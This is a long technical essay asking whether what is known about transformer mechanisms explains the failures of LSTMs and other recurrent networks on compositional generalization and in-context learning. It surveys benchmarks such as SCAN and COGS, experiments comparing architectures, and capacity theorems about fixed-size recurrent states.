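# Whether We Understand Transformers Well Enough to Explain Why Earlier Architectures Failed

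## What the question means and what would answer it

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) by giving each position direct access to the positions before it. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and nearly all of today's large language models use it. Before that, language processing relied mostly on recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store what they retain in a fixed-size state. The dominant recurrent design was long short-term memory, or LSTM. Researchers widely reported that these networks struggled to recombine familiar parts in new ways and to pick up a task from examples in the input. Transformers do both much better, and researchers have traced some of the internal mechanisms they use. This doesn't settle whether those mechanisms explain the older networks' failures, because transformers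 were also much larger and trained on far more data.

### The argument of 1988

Before the LSTM existed, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks were the wrong kind of system to explain thought. Their main evidence was a property they called systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl", for example, also understands "the girl loves John". Someone learning from a phrase book could memorize one sentence without the other, but no native speaker understands only one. If a mind builds the thought from parts (John, loving, the girl), it can arrange them either way. On their account, a network that merely passes activity along weighted connections has no such parts, so nothing in it ensures that a network able to understand one sentence can also understand the other.

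They also argued from productivity, the capacity to understand an unlimited number of sentences. One can give a Turing machine more tape without changing its program, but adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore its computation. They concluded that networks cannot have an expandable memory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network can implement a symbol-processing machine. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to chatGPT*, therefore read the argument as a dilemma. Either networks fail to behave systematically, or they succeed by implementing a symbol system, in which case the symbol system explains their success. The same review reports a reply by David Chalmers, who pointed out that the argument rests on features that every network has, including one that implements a symbol system. The argument would therefore prove that such an implementation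 isn't systematic either, which is absurd. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another reply, by Aizawa, that a machine that computes over the symbols "John", "Mary" and "loves" may still be able to represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, grant that one can contrive a symbol system with such gaps, but observe that creating them takes extra rules, so symbol systems are systematic by default, unlike networks.

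The 1988 argument applies to transformers as much as to LSTMs, so it cannot explain why one did better than the other. Russin and colleagues note that the features that troubled Fodor and Pylyshyn look largely unchanged in a transformer, which has no explicit rules and no built-in sensitivity to the constituents of a sentence.

Researchers disagree about how much better transformers are than earlier architectures. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) write in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* that transformers have succeeded at symbol manipulation, contrary to decades of predictions, but that their failures are often dramatic. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to the 1988 challenge. They tested it on 100 randomly generated strings, trying each one under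 every assignment of words to meanings. The network was always right on 51 strings and always wrong on 25.

They also distinguish behaving systematically from explaining why. Take a language with four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that lists all four behaves perfectly systematically, but nothing about a list explains why it is complete. Research on mechanisms could supply that explanation by examining whether the network contains a list or something with parts.

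### A fixed state, and a look back

A recurrent network applies the same function at every step:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the current token, turned into a list of numbers, and h_t is the state after the network reads it. In the simplest version, the Elman network, f multiplies the old state and the current token by learned weights, adds the results and squashes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. Information from the past can affect a later output only if h_t retains it.

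An LSTM adds a memory cell and three gates. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the current token and its previous state. The forget gate scales what the cell holds, the input gate scales what enters it, and the output gate controls how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, a memory can pass almost unchanged through many steps. This also helps training, because the error signal in a plain recurrent network tends to shrink as it travels back through the steps.

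Attention works differently. At each position a transformer multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant at this position, the key encodes what kind a position holds, and the value is the content that moves if the two match. The formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a key. Multiplying queries by keys gives a matching score for each pair of positions, and the softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In a language model a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

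Suppose a prompt has paired A with 2 and C with 3, and now C appears again, so that the right output is 3. Let the position that holds the 2 have key (1, 0), let the position that holds the 3 have key (0, 1), and let the second C produce the query (0, 4). The matching scores are 0 and 4. Division by √2 gives 0 and 2.83, and the softmax gives weights of about 0.06 and 0.94. The output is 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 3 = 2.94, close to 3. Had A come back instead, with the query (4, 0), the output would have been 2.06. (The example takes for granted that the key for C already sits where the 3 is. An earlier layer has to put it there, which is half the work of an induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.)

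The same two numbers can also go into a recurrent network whose state is a single number, updated by the rule h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t. After 2 the state is 2, and after 3 it is 4. But the sequence 4, 2 also ends in state 4, so no later step can distinguish the two histories. Gates would allow the network to keep the 2 and shut out the 3, or the reverse, but it must set them before the input shows whether A or C will come back. A wider state could hold both numbers. Real recurrent networks have hundreds or thousands of numbers in their state, so the example shows a pressure on memory but doesn't prove that recall is impossible. Attention avoids this pressure by keeping the keys and values of every earlier position, but its memory therefore grows with the input.

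State-space models (SSMs), of which Mamba is the best known, are recurrent too, but their update is linear in the state:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

In Mamba the matrices may depend on the current token but not on the previous state, whereas an LSTM's gates depend on both. This restriction speeds up training by keeping each step linear in the state. A computer can group linear steps in any order, so it can process 1,024 tokens in about ten parallel rounds instead of 1,024 successive steps. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) shows that removing the previous state from an LSTM's gates lets the network train in parallel, though it is then no longer quite an LSTM. The restriction also limits what the model can compute. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), an SSM with an added nonlinearity can solve hard state-tracking problems (updating a record of a situation through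 a sequence of changes), but it is less clear how to train such a model in parallel.

### Recombining parts, and learning from the prompt

Compositional generalization means handling new combinations of familiar parts. In SCAN, the best-known benchmark of this kind, a network might be trained on the commands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", then tested on "jump twice". The test input contains only the command, so everything else the network needs must come from its weights.

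In-context learning means performing a task from information or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The simplest case is associative recall, returning the value that was paired with a given key earlier in the input. For example, after A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the answer is 3. A richer case from Smolensky and colleagues requires recombination, which associative recall does not. The prompt shows the sentence "the program was translated by a compiler" rewritten as "translated (a compiler, the program)", followed by a new sentence about a big dog and a small black cat that chased it. The model has to extract the template from a single example and put the new words in the right slots.

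That last task involves both abilities, and so does the one Lake and Baroni used. Their prompt defines three invented words, "dax", "fep" and "kiki", each as a colored disc. It also shows that "dax blicket" means three discs of the dax color and "fep blicket" three of the fep color. To answer the query "kiki blicket", the network must infer from the prompt what "blicket" does (in-context learning) and apply that rule to "kiki", a word that has never appeared beside "blicket" (compositional generalization).

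Experimental evidence suggests that the overlap goes beyond the design of such tasks. *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports that a transformer trained from scratch in a way that rewards in-context learning did significantly better on established tests of compositional generalization than transformers trained without that reward. Training on more in-context problems improved the results further. If a transformer recombines well partly because it can use examples in its prompt, then an older test in which the network was given only a command measured something different, and comparing the transformer's score with the earlier network's will mislead.

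### Four ways to explain an older failure

Suppose an LSTM failed at a task on which a transformer succeeds. One possible explanation is that the LSTM cannot represent the solution, meaning that no setting of its weights computes the right answers. This is a mathematical claim that needs a proof, and the proof holds only for the sizes and numerical precision it assumes. The productivity argument of 1988 was of this type, but it has not held up as a general claim about networks and symbols. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) cites theoretical work by Smolensky from 1990 showing that networks can capture compositional structure, and argues that systematic behavior is possible for networks but not straightforward.

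Another possibility is that suitable weights exist but training does not find them. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) may report a case of this. It compared a transformer with plain recurrent networks and LSTMs matched for depth, number of parameters and hidden layer size, using the same training sequences and a wide search over training settings. The recurrent networks never achieved in-context learning. A shortage of data or parameters is therefore an unlikely reason for this particular failure, but the result doesn't show whether suitable weights don't exist or training failed to find them. Settling that would require writing down weights that solve the task, or proving that there are none.

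The result also doesn't extend to in-context learning in general. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) compared four architectures on a different in-context task. With at least 17 examples in the prompt, the transformer, the LSTM and the GRU (a gated network related to the LSTM) did not differ significantly, and only the ungated Elman network did worse. So an LSTM can learn in context on at least some tasks, and any explanation of its failures has to be specific enough to allow for that.

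The older network may also find the solution but need more capacity to do so. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested LSTMs and transformers on sequences that each came from a random process in which the next symbol depended either on the previous symbol alone or on the previous three. The network had to work out which from the sequence itself and predict accordingly. LSTMs could do this, but they needed significantly more capacity than transformers to do it consistently. At the network sizes people could train in 2016, this need for more capacity would have looked exactly like an inability to learn the task.

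Finally, the older network may never have had comparable data or scale. Russin and colleagues call scale perhaps the single most important difference between modern networks and their predecessors. This explanation is hard to separate from architecture, because reading step by step is also what made recurrent networks slow to train on long sequences. Architecture may have mattered mainly by making scale practical, in which case a circuit inside the transformer would not explain why older networks failed. The historical record cannot settle this, since hardly anyone trained very large LSTMs. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) makes such training possible by treating the whole sequence of updates as one system of equations and solving it in parallel by successive approximation, which took three rounds for the networks tested. Adapted LSTM and GRU models of 7 billion parameters,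 trained this way, predicted text about as accurately as transformers of similar size. The adaptation simplified how the parts of the state interact, so these are not quite the networks of the 1990s, and a good average score on text may hide a weakness at recall or recombination. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that recurrence alone ruled out competitive language modeling.

### What a sufficient explanation has to pass

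The sections that follow hold each proposed explanation to four tests. The first asks for a mechanism in the transformer that a causal intervention confirms. An intervention replaces or removes an internal activation to see whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, give a clean example with associative recall. They run the network on a prompt, then on a copy in which one key is corrupted so that the answer is no longer recoverable. During the corrupted run they put back the activation from the intact run at a single place and see how much of the correct answer returns:

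score = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_intact − p_corrupted)

Each p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. If p is 0.95 for the intact prompt, 0.05 for the corrupted one and 0.86 after the repair, the score is 0.9, which means most of the relevant information passed through that place. A correlation between an activation and the answer would not show this.

An explanation must also show that the older network lacks the mechanism or has a weaker form of it, and that this difference is associated with the failure. The second condition matters because a network can lack the transformer's mechanism and still have the ability. Arora and colleagues found that attention networks link each key to its value at the value's own position and fetch the link later, while Mamba does the whole retrieval at the final query. On plain recall, the attention networks reached 100% and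 Mamba about 91%. But in one setting of a harder version with tree-shaped data, Mamba scored 92% and attention 81%.

Another test is to transplant the mechanism into the architecture that lacks it and see whether the missing ability appears. Arora and colleagues came close to doing this in reverse, by removing a component from Mamba. The component was a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few just before it. Without it, Mamba failed to learn associative recall, and accuracy jumped once the convolution was wide enough to include one previous token. This is good evidence about what Mamba needs, but a transplant into an LSTM would be better evidence about LSTMs. The smaller the added part, the more the test would tell us, since an LSTM with full attention added is already close to being a transformer. Even a successful transplant would show only that the part was enough to repair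 the failure, which more data might also have repaired.

For that reason, the last test is a comparison matched for data, parameters and compute. Matching all three at once is difficult because attention's compute grows with the square of the input's length, while a recurrent network's grows only in proportion to it. Two models with equal parameters and data can therefore differ considerably in compute. A study that matches only two should state which one it left unmatched. The older network also needs as careful a search for good training settings as the newer one.

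A description of a transformer circuit, however detailed, meets only the first of these demands. It shows how one network succeeds, but the question is why a different network failed. The older network may contain the same circuit, reach the same answers by another route, or be able to learn the circuit from more data, and the description is compatible with all of these. Smolensky and colleagues similarly distinguish how training produces a network capable of in-context learning, how trained models do it, and how such networks can do it at all. They programmed a transformer-like network by hand, which addresses the last question. It proves that the machinery can process abstract templates, but it doesn't show whether any trained model does so in the same way, let alone why an LSTM did not.

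### State-space models are not LSTMs

Much of the mechanistic evidence on recurrent models comes from state-space models. Arora and colleagues compared attention with Mamba, Based, H3, Hyena and BaseConv, but not with an LSTM. That choice makes sense for people who want to build efficient language models now, but the networks that failed historically were mostly LSTMs and their relatives. Applying findings about Mamba to the LSTM needs an argument, because the LSTM could be more capable than Mamba in some ways and less capable in others. The LSTM's update is nonlinear and its gates respond to its own state, so it may track changing situations that a linear model cannot. But it may be worse at recall, because Mamba's recall depends on a short convolution that a standard LSTM lacks.

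Mamba and the LSTM both have a fixed-size state. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) states that recurrent networks in general must keep whatever they will need from the past in one state vector, because they cannot go back and compute it again. A result about Mamba that follows from this constraint alone also applies to the LSTM, but if the result depends on Mamba's linearity or convolution, someone would have to repeat the experiment on an LSTM.

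## What earlier networks failed at, and what they did not

The best-known experiments showing that recurrent networks failed to recombine familiar parts date from 2018, and those showing that they failed to learn from the prompt date from 2022. But transformers trained from scratch mostly failed the same recombination tests, and in later experiments recurrent networks learned from the prompt on a task where they had seemed unable to. This leaves less to explain about why earlier networks failed than the usual account suggests.

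### SCAN and the held-out verb

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands into actions. A grammar with 13 words generates 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct answer. For example, in "jump opposite left after walk around left", the word "after" means that the actions for the second half come first. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times (LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK). "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping (LTURN LTURN JUMP), so the full answer has 11 actions.

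The networks had two recurrent parts, an encoder that read the command and a decoder that produced the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs in 180 configurations and trained each one five times. Half of the configurations used an older form of attention, which lets a recurrent decoder look back at the encoder's state for every word of the command. The scores below are for the best configuration on each test.

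An LSTM trained on a random 80% of the commands answered 99.8% of the rest correctly. When trained on only 4%, it still reached about 93%. So gated recurrent networks do recombine parts when the new commands resemble the old ones. Elman networks without attention stayed below 1.5%, but they did just as badly on the commands they had trained on, so they had never learned the task.

Another experiment trained networks on commands with answers of up to 22 actions and tested them on commands with answers of 24 to 48. A GRU with attention scored highest, at 20.8%. It failed partly because it stopped at the wrong point. When the experimenters supplied the correct length, the same network reached 60.2%, though its accuracy still fell from 96% on answers of 24 actions to 23% on answers of 48.

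In the most famous test, the training set contained "jump" only on its own, along with every kind of command for "walk", "run" and "look". The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice" and "jump around left". The best one, an LSTM with attention, got 1.2% right. When the held-out command was "turn left" instead, the best score was 90.3%. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the action sequences the networks produced in training. A network that has never seen "turn left twice" has still produced the action LTURN many times, because "walk left" requires it, but it has produced JUMP only in response to "jump" alone. The encoder's states are consistent with this explanation. The state for "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to the state for "look" (1 means the same direction), while the nearest neighbor of "jump" scored only 0.15.

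With 8 composed "jump" commands added to training, the best network reached 38.3% on the others, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. It could therefore learn how "jump" combines with other words, but it needed far more evidence than a learner applying a rule would need. The original test may also have been unfair, because nothing in the training data establishes that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni concede that their setup may be too opaque for a model that lacks this evidence. But they found the same weakness in a small translation experiment. After training that included 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation, an LSTM with attention correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions.

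These experiments already included something close to a transplant test, because many of the recurrent networks had attention over the whole command. Attention barely improved their results on "jump", so the missing ability was not looking back at the input, at least in the form available in 2018.

### Transformers on the same tests

*Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (Jiang and Bansal, 2021) lists published results for a plain transformer trained from scratch on SCAN. The transformer scored 1.0% on the held-out verb, 0% on long answers, and between 0.4% and 1.6% on three harder splits called MCD (maximum compound divergence). The MCD splits keep individual words about equally common in training and test but make their combinations as different as possible. One of them, for example, leaves out "around left twice" but keeps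 "around left thrice" and "opposite left twice". An LSTM with attention did slightly better on four of the five tests but also failed all of them.

Convolutional networks, which combine each position with a fixed window of neighbors, did much better on the held-out verb. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) compared them with transformers and LSTMs in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* The paper also used a split that Loula and colleagues introduced in 2018, in which "around" and "right" never occur together in training. In the table, the recurrent scores in the first three rows come from Lake and Baroni. The MCD scores and the transformer's score on long answers come from the list in Jiang and Bansal, and the rest come from Chaabouni and colleagues.

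| SCAN test (% correct) | Recurrent | Transformer | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Longer answers | 20.8 | 0 | – |
| Held-out "jump" | 1.2 | 3.4 | 69.2 |
| "Around" with "right" | 2.5 | 97.6 | 56.7 |
| Three MCD splits | 1.4–6.5 | 0.4–1.6 | – |

The expected advantage of transformers over recurrent networks appears only on "around right". Even there, the LSTM's score comes from an earlier study, so the two networks did not go through the same search for good settings. The convolutional network's success also has limits. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) reports that the network's errors were unsystematic, which suggests that it had not fully mastered any of the rules.

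Chaabouni and colleagues also moved parts of the convolutional design into the transformer. A gate that scales the output of attention raised the score on "jump" from 3.4% to 17.2%. Adding a learned adjustment for the distance between two words raised it to 43.0%, and the score on "around right" stayed above 92%. But when they kept the gate and replaced attention with convolutions, "around right" fell to 38.4%. It was 97.6% when they instead restricted attention to a short window. Both versions use only nearby words, so the difference probably lies in how they weight those words. Attention weights them by content, whereas a convolution applies the same weights every time. This is some of the better evidence that attention itself helps with recombination, though it covers only one kind of combination in a very small language.

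A different addition fixed the "jump" failure in both recurrent networks and transformers. It gives each word two vectors, one for its function in the command and one for the action it stands for. An LSTM-style recurrent network with this change scored 98.8% on the held-out verb, and a transformer that Jiang and Bansal modified in the same way scored 95.8%. Both networks still did badly on long answers and the MCD splits. Since the same change fixed the failure in both, neither recurrence nor the lack of a transformer's attention can have been the whole cause.

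For the remaining splits, Jiang and Bansal trained their modified transformer to predict two extra sequences alongside the actions. Without them, it would often carry out "jump around left" three times when the command asked for two, apparently because it had matched the whole phrase to a similar one from training. For "walk left thrice", whose answer is LTURN WALK repeated three times, one sequence is 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, which counts the repetitions still to come. The other is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which counts the steps remaining within each repetition. With these sequences, the best runs' accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on long answers, and from under 8% to 100% on all three MCD splits. On one MCD split, 418 training examples were enough for 97.8%.

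The transformer could thus represent and run a general solution, but ordinary training on commands and actions hadn't led to one. The extra sequences do give away a good deal, since Jiang and Bansal derived them from the grammar that generates SCAN. They also helped a recurrent network. On gSCAN, a related test in which the commands refer to a small grid world, the same kind of supervision doubled an LSTM's score at combining adverbs with new verbs, from 14% to 28%. (Another route, training a network on many reshuffled versions of the task, belongs with the mechanisms for assigning symbols to roles.)

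Large-scale pretraining solved only part of the problem. T5-11B, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, scored 98.3% on the held-out verb in Jiang and Bansal's list, but 3.3% on long answers and between 2.4% and 16.8% on the MCD splits. The "jump" failure of 2018 may therefore have come more from a lack of prior exposure to words than from recurrence, although confirming this would require testing a recurrent network with comparable pretraining.

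### How much was tuning

SCAN is small and artificial, and researchers soon built broader tests. Hupkes and colleagues split compositionality into five questions: whether a network recombines known parts, whether it handles longer inputs, whether it builds up meanings locally from smaller parts, whether replacing a word with a synonym changes its answers, and whether it favors rules or exceptions during training. Their dataset, PCFG SET, consists of operations on strings. For example, "reverse copy" followed by five symbols means giving those symbols in the opposite order. They tested a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a transformer, and found strengths and weaknesses in all three. The transformer scored 72% on new combinations and 50% on longer problems.

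*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that much of this shortfall came from how people had set up the transformer. Training it for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25 raised the two scores to 87% and 65%. Two further changes raised them to 96% and 85%. The first was to reuse the same weights in every layer, so that an operation learned once is available at every stage. The second was to encode the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs some information about position. With absolute positions, it tends to learn where training answers ended rather than when an answer is complete.

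Their results on COGS, a test that translates English sentences into logical formulas, show how much a reported failure can depend on training details. The original transformer baseline scored 35%, and changing only the random seed in its code lowered the score to 2.5%. The code used early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stops improving. But every reasonable model soon gets nearly 100% on familiar sentences, so that measure gives almost no information about accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Switching off early stopping in the original code raised the score from 35% to 65%, and other adjustments brought it to 81%.

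Performance on long SCAN answers improved less than the headline result suggests. With the new position encoding and shared layers, the transformer scored 100% when training included answers of up to 26 actions, but only 20% at the original limit of 22, almost exactly what the best GRU scored in 2018. Csordás and colleagues point out that the lower limit also removes from training some combinations that 80% of the test commands need. On the MCD splits of CFQ, a benchmark for translating questions into database queries, the average score rose only from 19% to 20%.

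Only transformers were retuned. Longer training and better stopping rules don't depend on attention, so they might have helped recurrent networks too. Comparing a transformer from after 2021 with a recurrent baseline from before it will exaggerate the effect of architecture. Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks are a partial exception, because they were trained for a fixed amount and tuned through an extensive search.

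Tuning did not fix the transformer's failure on new sentence structures in COGS. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, separate 18 kinds of test sentence that put a known word in a new place from three that need a new structure. The first group includes using "hedgehog" as an object after seeing it only as a subject. The second includes "the cake on the table burned" after training in which phrases like "on the table" modified only objects. The improved transformer of Csordás and colleagues scored 95% on the first group and 0% on each of the three structural kinds. Because the first group makes up 18 of the 21 kinds, the model's overall score was still 81%.

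Pretraining did not help much here either. BART and T5, two pretrained transformers, scored 0% on the cake sentences and at most 12% on deeper nesting of phrases. The cake sentences are no longer than those in training, so length cannot be the only problem. Yao and Koller also trained a small classifier that could recover the sentence structure from the encoder's output, which means that the information was there but the decoder had not learned to use it. Parsers with tree structure built in scored between 78% and 100%.

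Their own experiments cover only transformers, and their evidence on recurrent networks comes from earlier studies, including one in which LSTMs could not learn to close nested brackets. The evidence consistently suggests that structure is hard for both families, but the evidence for transformers is stronger.

Recurrent networks have also done well in some studies. Hupkes and colleagues review one in which an LSTM matched verbs to distant subjects even in sentences of nonsense words. In another study they review, on logical inference, an LSTM did as well as a transformer when trained on the full training set and better when trained on less data. Transformers had the advantage on school mathematics, where they were better at handling larger numbers and more steps. These results do not establish a general ranking of the two architectures.

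### Learning from the prompt

For in-context learning, the first comparisons did favor transformers. In the 2022 study *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, matched recurrent networks never learned in context. The study used images of handwritten characters, and each sequence showed eight labeled images and then a ninth to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorize the labels in its weights or read them from the sequence. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, which made it useful to read the label from the sequence. The test used new characters with randomly assigned labels, so only the sequence contained the answer.

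Transformers passed this test only when their training data had bursty sequences and a large number of different characters, and they improved as that number rose from 100 to 1,600. Without such data they failed, as the recurrent networks did. Architecture alone therefore did not produce the ability, even in this experiment, which people cite as evidence that architecture matters.

A year earlier, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues had obtained a different result on synthetic text generated by hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states. *Is Attention Required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023), where ICL stands for in-context learning, summarizes their result as showing that LSTMs could learn in context on that text. Its introduction mistakenly credits the image result to Xie's group and the text result to the 2022 study, but the 2022 study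 itself describes the image experiment, and a later section of the 2023 paper attributes it correctly. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks differ.

Lee and colleagues then compared thirteen architectures: three recurrent networks, two convolutional ones, two transformers, and six newer designs such as Mamba. They trained each one from scratch on several tasks. In associative recall with a vocabulary of 20 symbols, every architecture's best run scored at least 96% after 31 examples. Every architecture also learned easy versions of linear regression (inferring a numerical rule from examples) and sorting points into clusters.

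The networks differed widely on harder versions of the task. The table gives recall accuracy after 31 examples with 40 symbols. The maximum score is probably about 80%, because the final key was random and sometimes had not appeared earlier.

| Architecture | Best run (%) | Average over runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Elman network | 40 | 11 |
| LSTM | 74 | 16 |
| GRU | 71 | 24 |
| Mamba | 80 | 80 |
| Transformer (GPT-2 design) | 80 | 79 |
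| Transformer (Llama 2 design) | 80 | 80 |

An LSTM can come close to a transformer on this task, but most LSTMs in the experiment did not. The runs differed in learning rate, number of layers and random seed, and Lee and colleagues attribute the recurrent networks' good scores to a few lucky combinations. Someone who tried only one or two settings would very likely have concluded that LSTMs cannot do recall. Mamba also has a fixed-size state but was as reliable as the transformers, so a fixed-size state alone cannot explain why the LSTM was unreliable at this scale.

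The same pattern appeared when they repeated the image experiment. On average, the recurrent networks memorized labels and failed the test. But in the best runs, all three types learned in context once 90% of the training sequences were bursty, and the GRU did so at 50%. This contradicts the 2022 result and answers a question it left open. Weights that solve the task evidently exist for these networks, and ordinary training can reach them, though it rarely does.

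The recurrent networks sometimes did better than the transformers on longer prompts. Training had used at most 31 examples before the query, and Lee and colleagues tested up to about a thousand. In recall with 20 symbols, the best LSTM stayed at 99%, while the best Llama 2 design fell from 100% to 5%. With 40 symbols, the LSTM also dropped, to 24%. The transformers' decline depended on how they encoded position. Versions with the original sinusoidal encoding, or with none, stayed nearly perfect in their best runs even with 40 symbols. In the hardest regression task, the best LSTM had a mean squared error of 4.4 after 31 examples, compared with 0.01 for the Llama 2 design. After 127 examples, the LSTM's error was 2.3 and the transformer's was 18.7.

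These were tiny networks, mostly with half a million parameters or fewer. Lee and colleagues also trained larger ones, with about 33 million parameters, on simple children's stories and gave them a few-shot task in plain English with the labels "happy" and "sad" swapped. Most architectures failed to follow the swapped labels, and the notable exception was Hyena, which is based on long convolutions and has no attention. Being a transformer was no guarantee of in-context learning at that size. (Differences in how well LSTMs and transformers use distant text become important at larger scales, and belong with the evidence on data and scale.)

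### The differences that survive

Held-out verbs, longer answers and new sentence structures do not belong on the list of things that transformers could do and recurrent networks could not, because transformers trained from scratch also failed at them without special help. The following differences remain:

- Transformers combined "around" with "right" after seeing each only with other words, and LSTMs did not. Replacing attention with convolutions removed much of this ability, but a comparison with an equally well-tuned LSTM is missing.
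- Transformers learned recall with many competing keys under most training settings. LSTMs and GRUs came close under a few settings and failed under most, and Elman networks did poorly even at their best.
- Transformers inferred a 20-dimensional linear rule almost exactly from 31 examples. The best LSTMs and GRUs managed only a rough approximation.
- When a task allowed either memorizing or reading the prompt, transformers came to read the prompt given enough bursty training data. Recurrent networks usually memorized, though all three types could learn to read the prompt.
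- On prompts much longer than those in training, LSTMs and GRUs often lost less accuracy than transformers with learned or rotary position encodings. In recall, other position encodings removed this disadvantage.

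## Reaching back to earlier tokens: attention against a fixed-size memory

The clearest remaining differences between transformers and recurrent networks involve finding something earlier in the prompt, such as one entry in a long list of pairs. The usual explanation is that a transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, while a recurrent network has to compress what it reads into a state of fixed size, often before it reaches the question. This has been proved to limit recurrent networks, but real ones fail at lengths far below the proven limits. In experiments from 2026, large recurrent models failed at retrieval even with only one phone number to remember.

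### How much a fixed state can hold

A state made of b bits can take at most 2^b different values. If two histories leave the network in the same state, it will behave identically after both. Suppose the task is to read n random tokens from a vocabulary of size V and then write them out again. There are Vⁿ possible strings, and the network can copy all of them only if each one leaves it in a different state. This requires

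n log₂ V ≤ b

A state of 1,024 numbers with 16 bits each holds 16,384 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so the state has room for about 1,050 such tokens.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) turns this argument into a theorem about average error. A network with S possible states can produce at most S different copies, so it miscopies at least a fraction 1 − S/Vⁿ of random n-token strings. In the example, the state could in principle hold any string of 1,049 tokens, but with 1,050 tokens the network would copy at most 1.4% of strings correctly.

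The theorem allows any rule for updating the state and any number of parameters, so it covers both LSTMs and Mamba, but it assumes that the tokens are random. Ordinary text is partly predictable, and a network that exploits this can store more text in the same number of bits. To test whether this predictability matters, Jelassi and colleagues had pretrained models copy passages of English and then the same passages with the words shuffled. Shuffling hurt both architectures, but it hurt Mamba more, and the largest Mamba model failed to copy any shuffled 300-token string correctly.

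The counting argument also applies to transformers, but their memory grows with the input, so they never reach the limit. Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer transformer that copies long strings using close to the least memory that any copying method needs. The first layer labels each position with the k tokens before it. The second compares the last k tokens of the output with these labels and copies the token at the matching position. The method can fail only if some run of k tokens occurs twice. For n random tokens from a vocabulary of size V, the probability of such a repeat is below n²/Vᵏ. With 26 letters, 300 tokens and k = 5, that is less than 0.8%. The width this transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

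### Storing everything because the question comes last

Most tasks require only a small part of the input, but a recurrent network may still have to store all of it. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, prove this for a task in which the network reads N tokens and then a position, and must return the token at that position. If Alice runs the network over the N tokens and sends Bob only the final state, Bob can recover every token by continuing the run from that state with each position in turn. The state must therefore contain at least N bits.

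A one-layer transformer can do the same task with a width that grows as log N. It gives each position a vector and looks for the one that matches the requested position. Because these vectors only need to differ enough for the softmax to pick out the right one, and don't need to be exactly perpendicular, N of them fit in a space whose dimension is proportional to log N.

In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) had earlier used a similar argument for sparse averaging, a task in which each position lists q others and the network must average their contents. The table combines their result with the copying theorem and the results of Bhattamishra and colleagues. N is the input length.

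| Task | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Copy N random tokens | Two layers, width grows as log N | State of about N log₂ V bits |
| Return the token at a given position | One layer, width grows as log N | State of at least N bits |
| Return the label of the most similar earlier item | Two layers, width grows as log N | State of at least N/2 bits |
| Decide whether two halves are identical | Two layers, width grows as log N | State grows in proportion to N |
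| Average q listed items | One attention unit, width grows with q | State grows in proportion to N |
| Check brackets nested at most two deep | One layer: size grows almost in proportion to N; two layers: small | Constant size |

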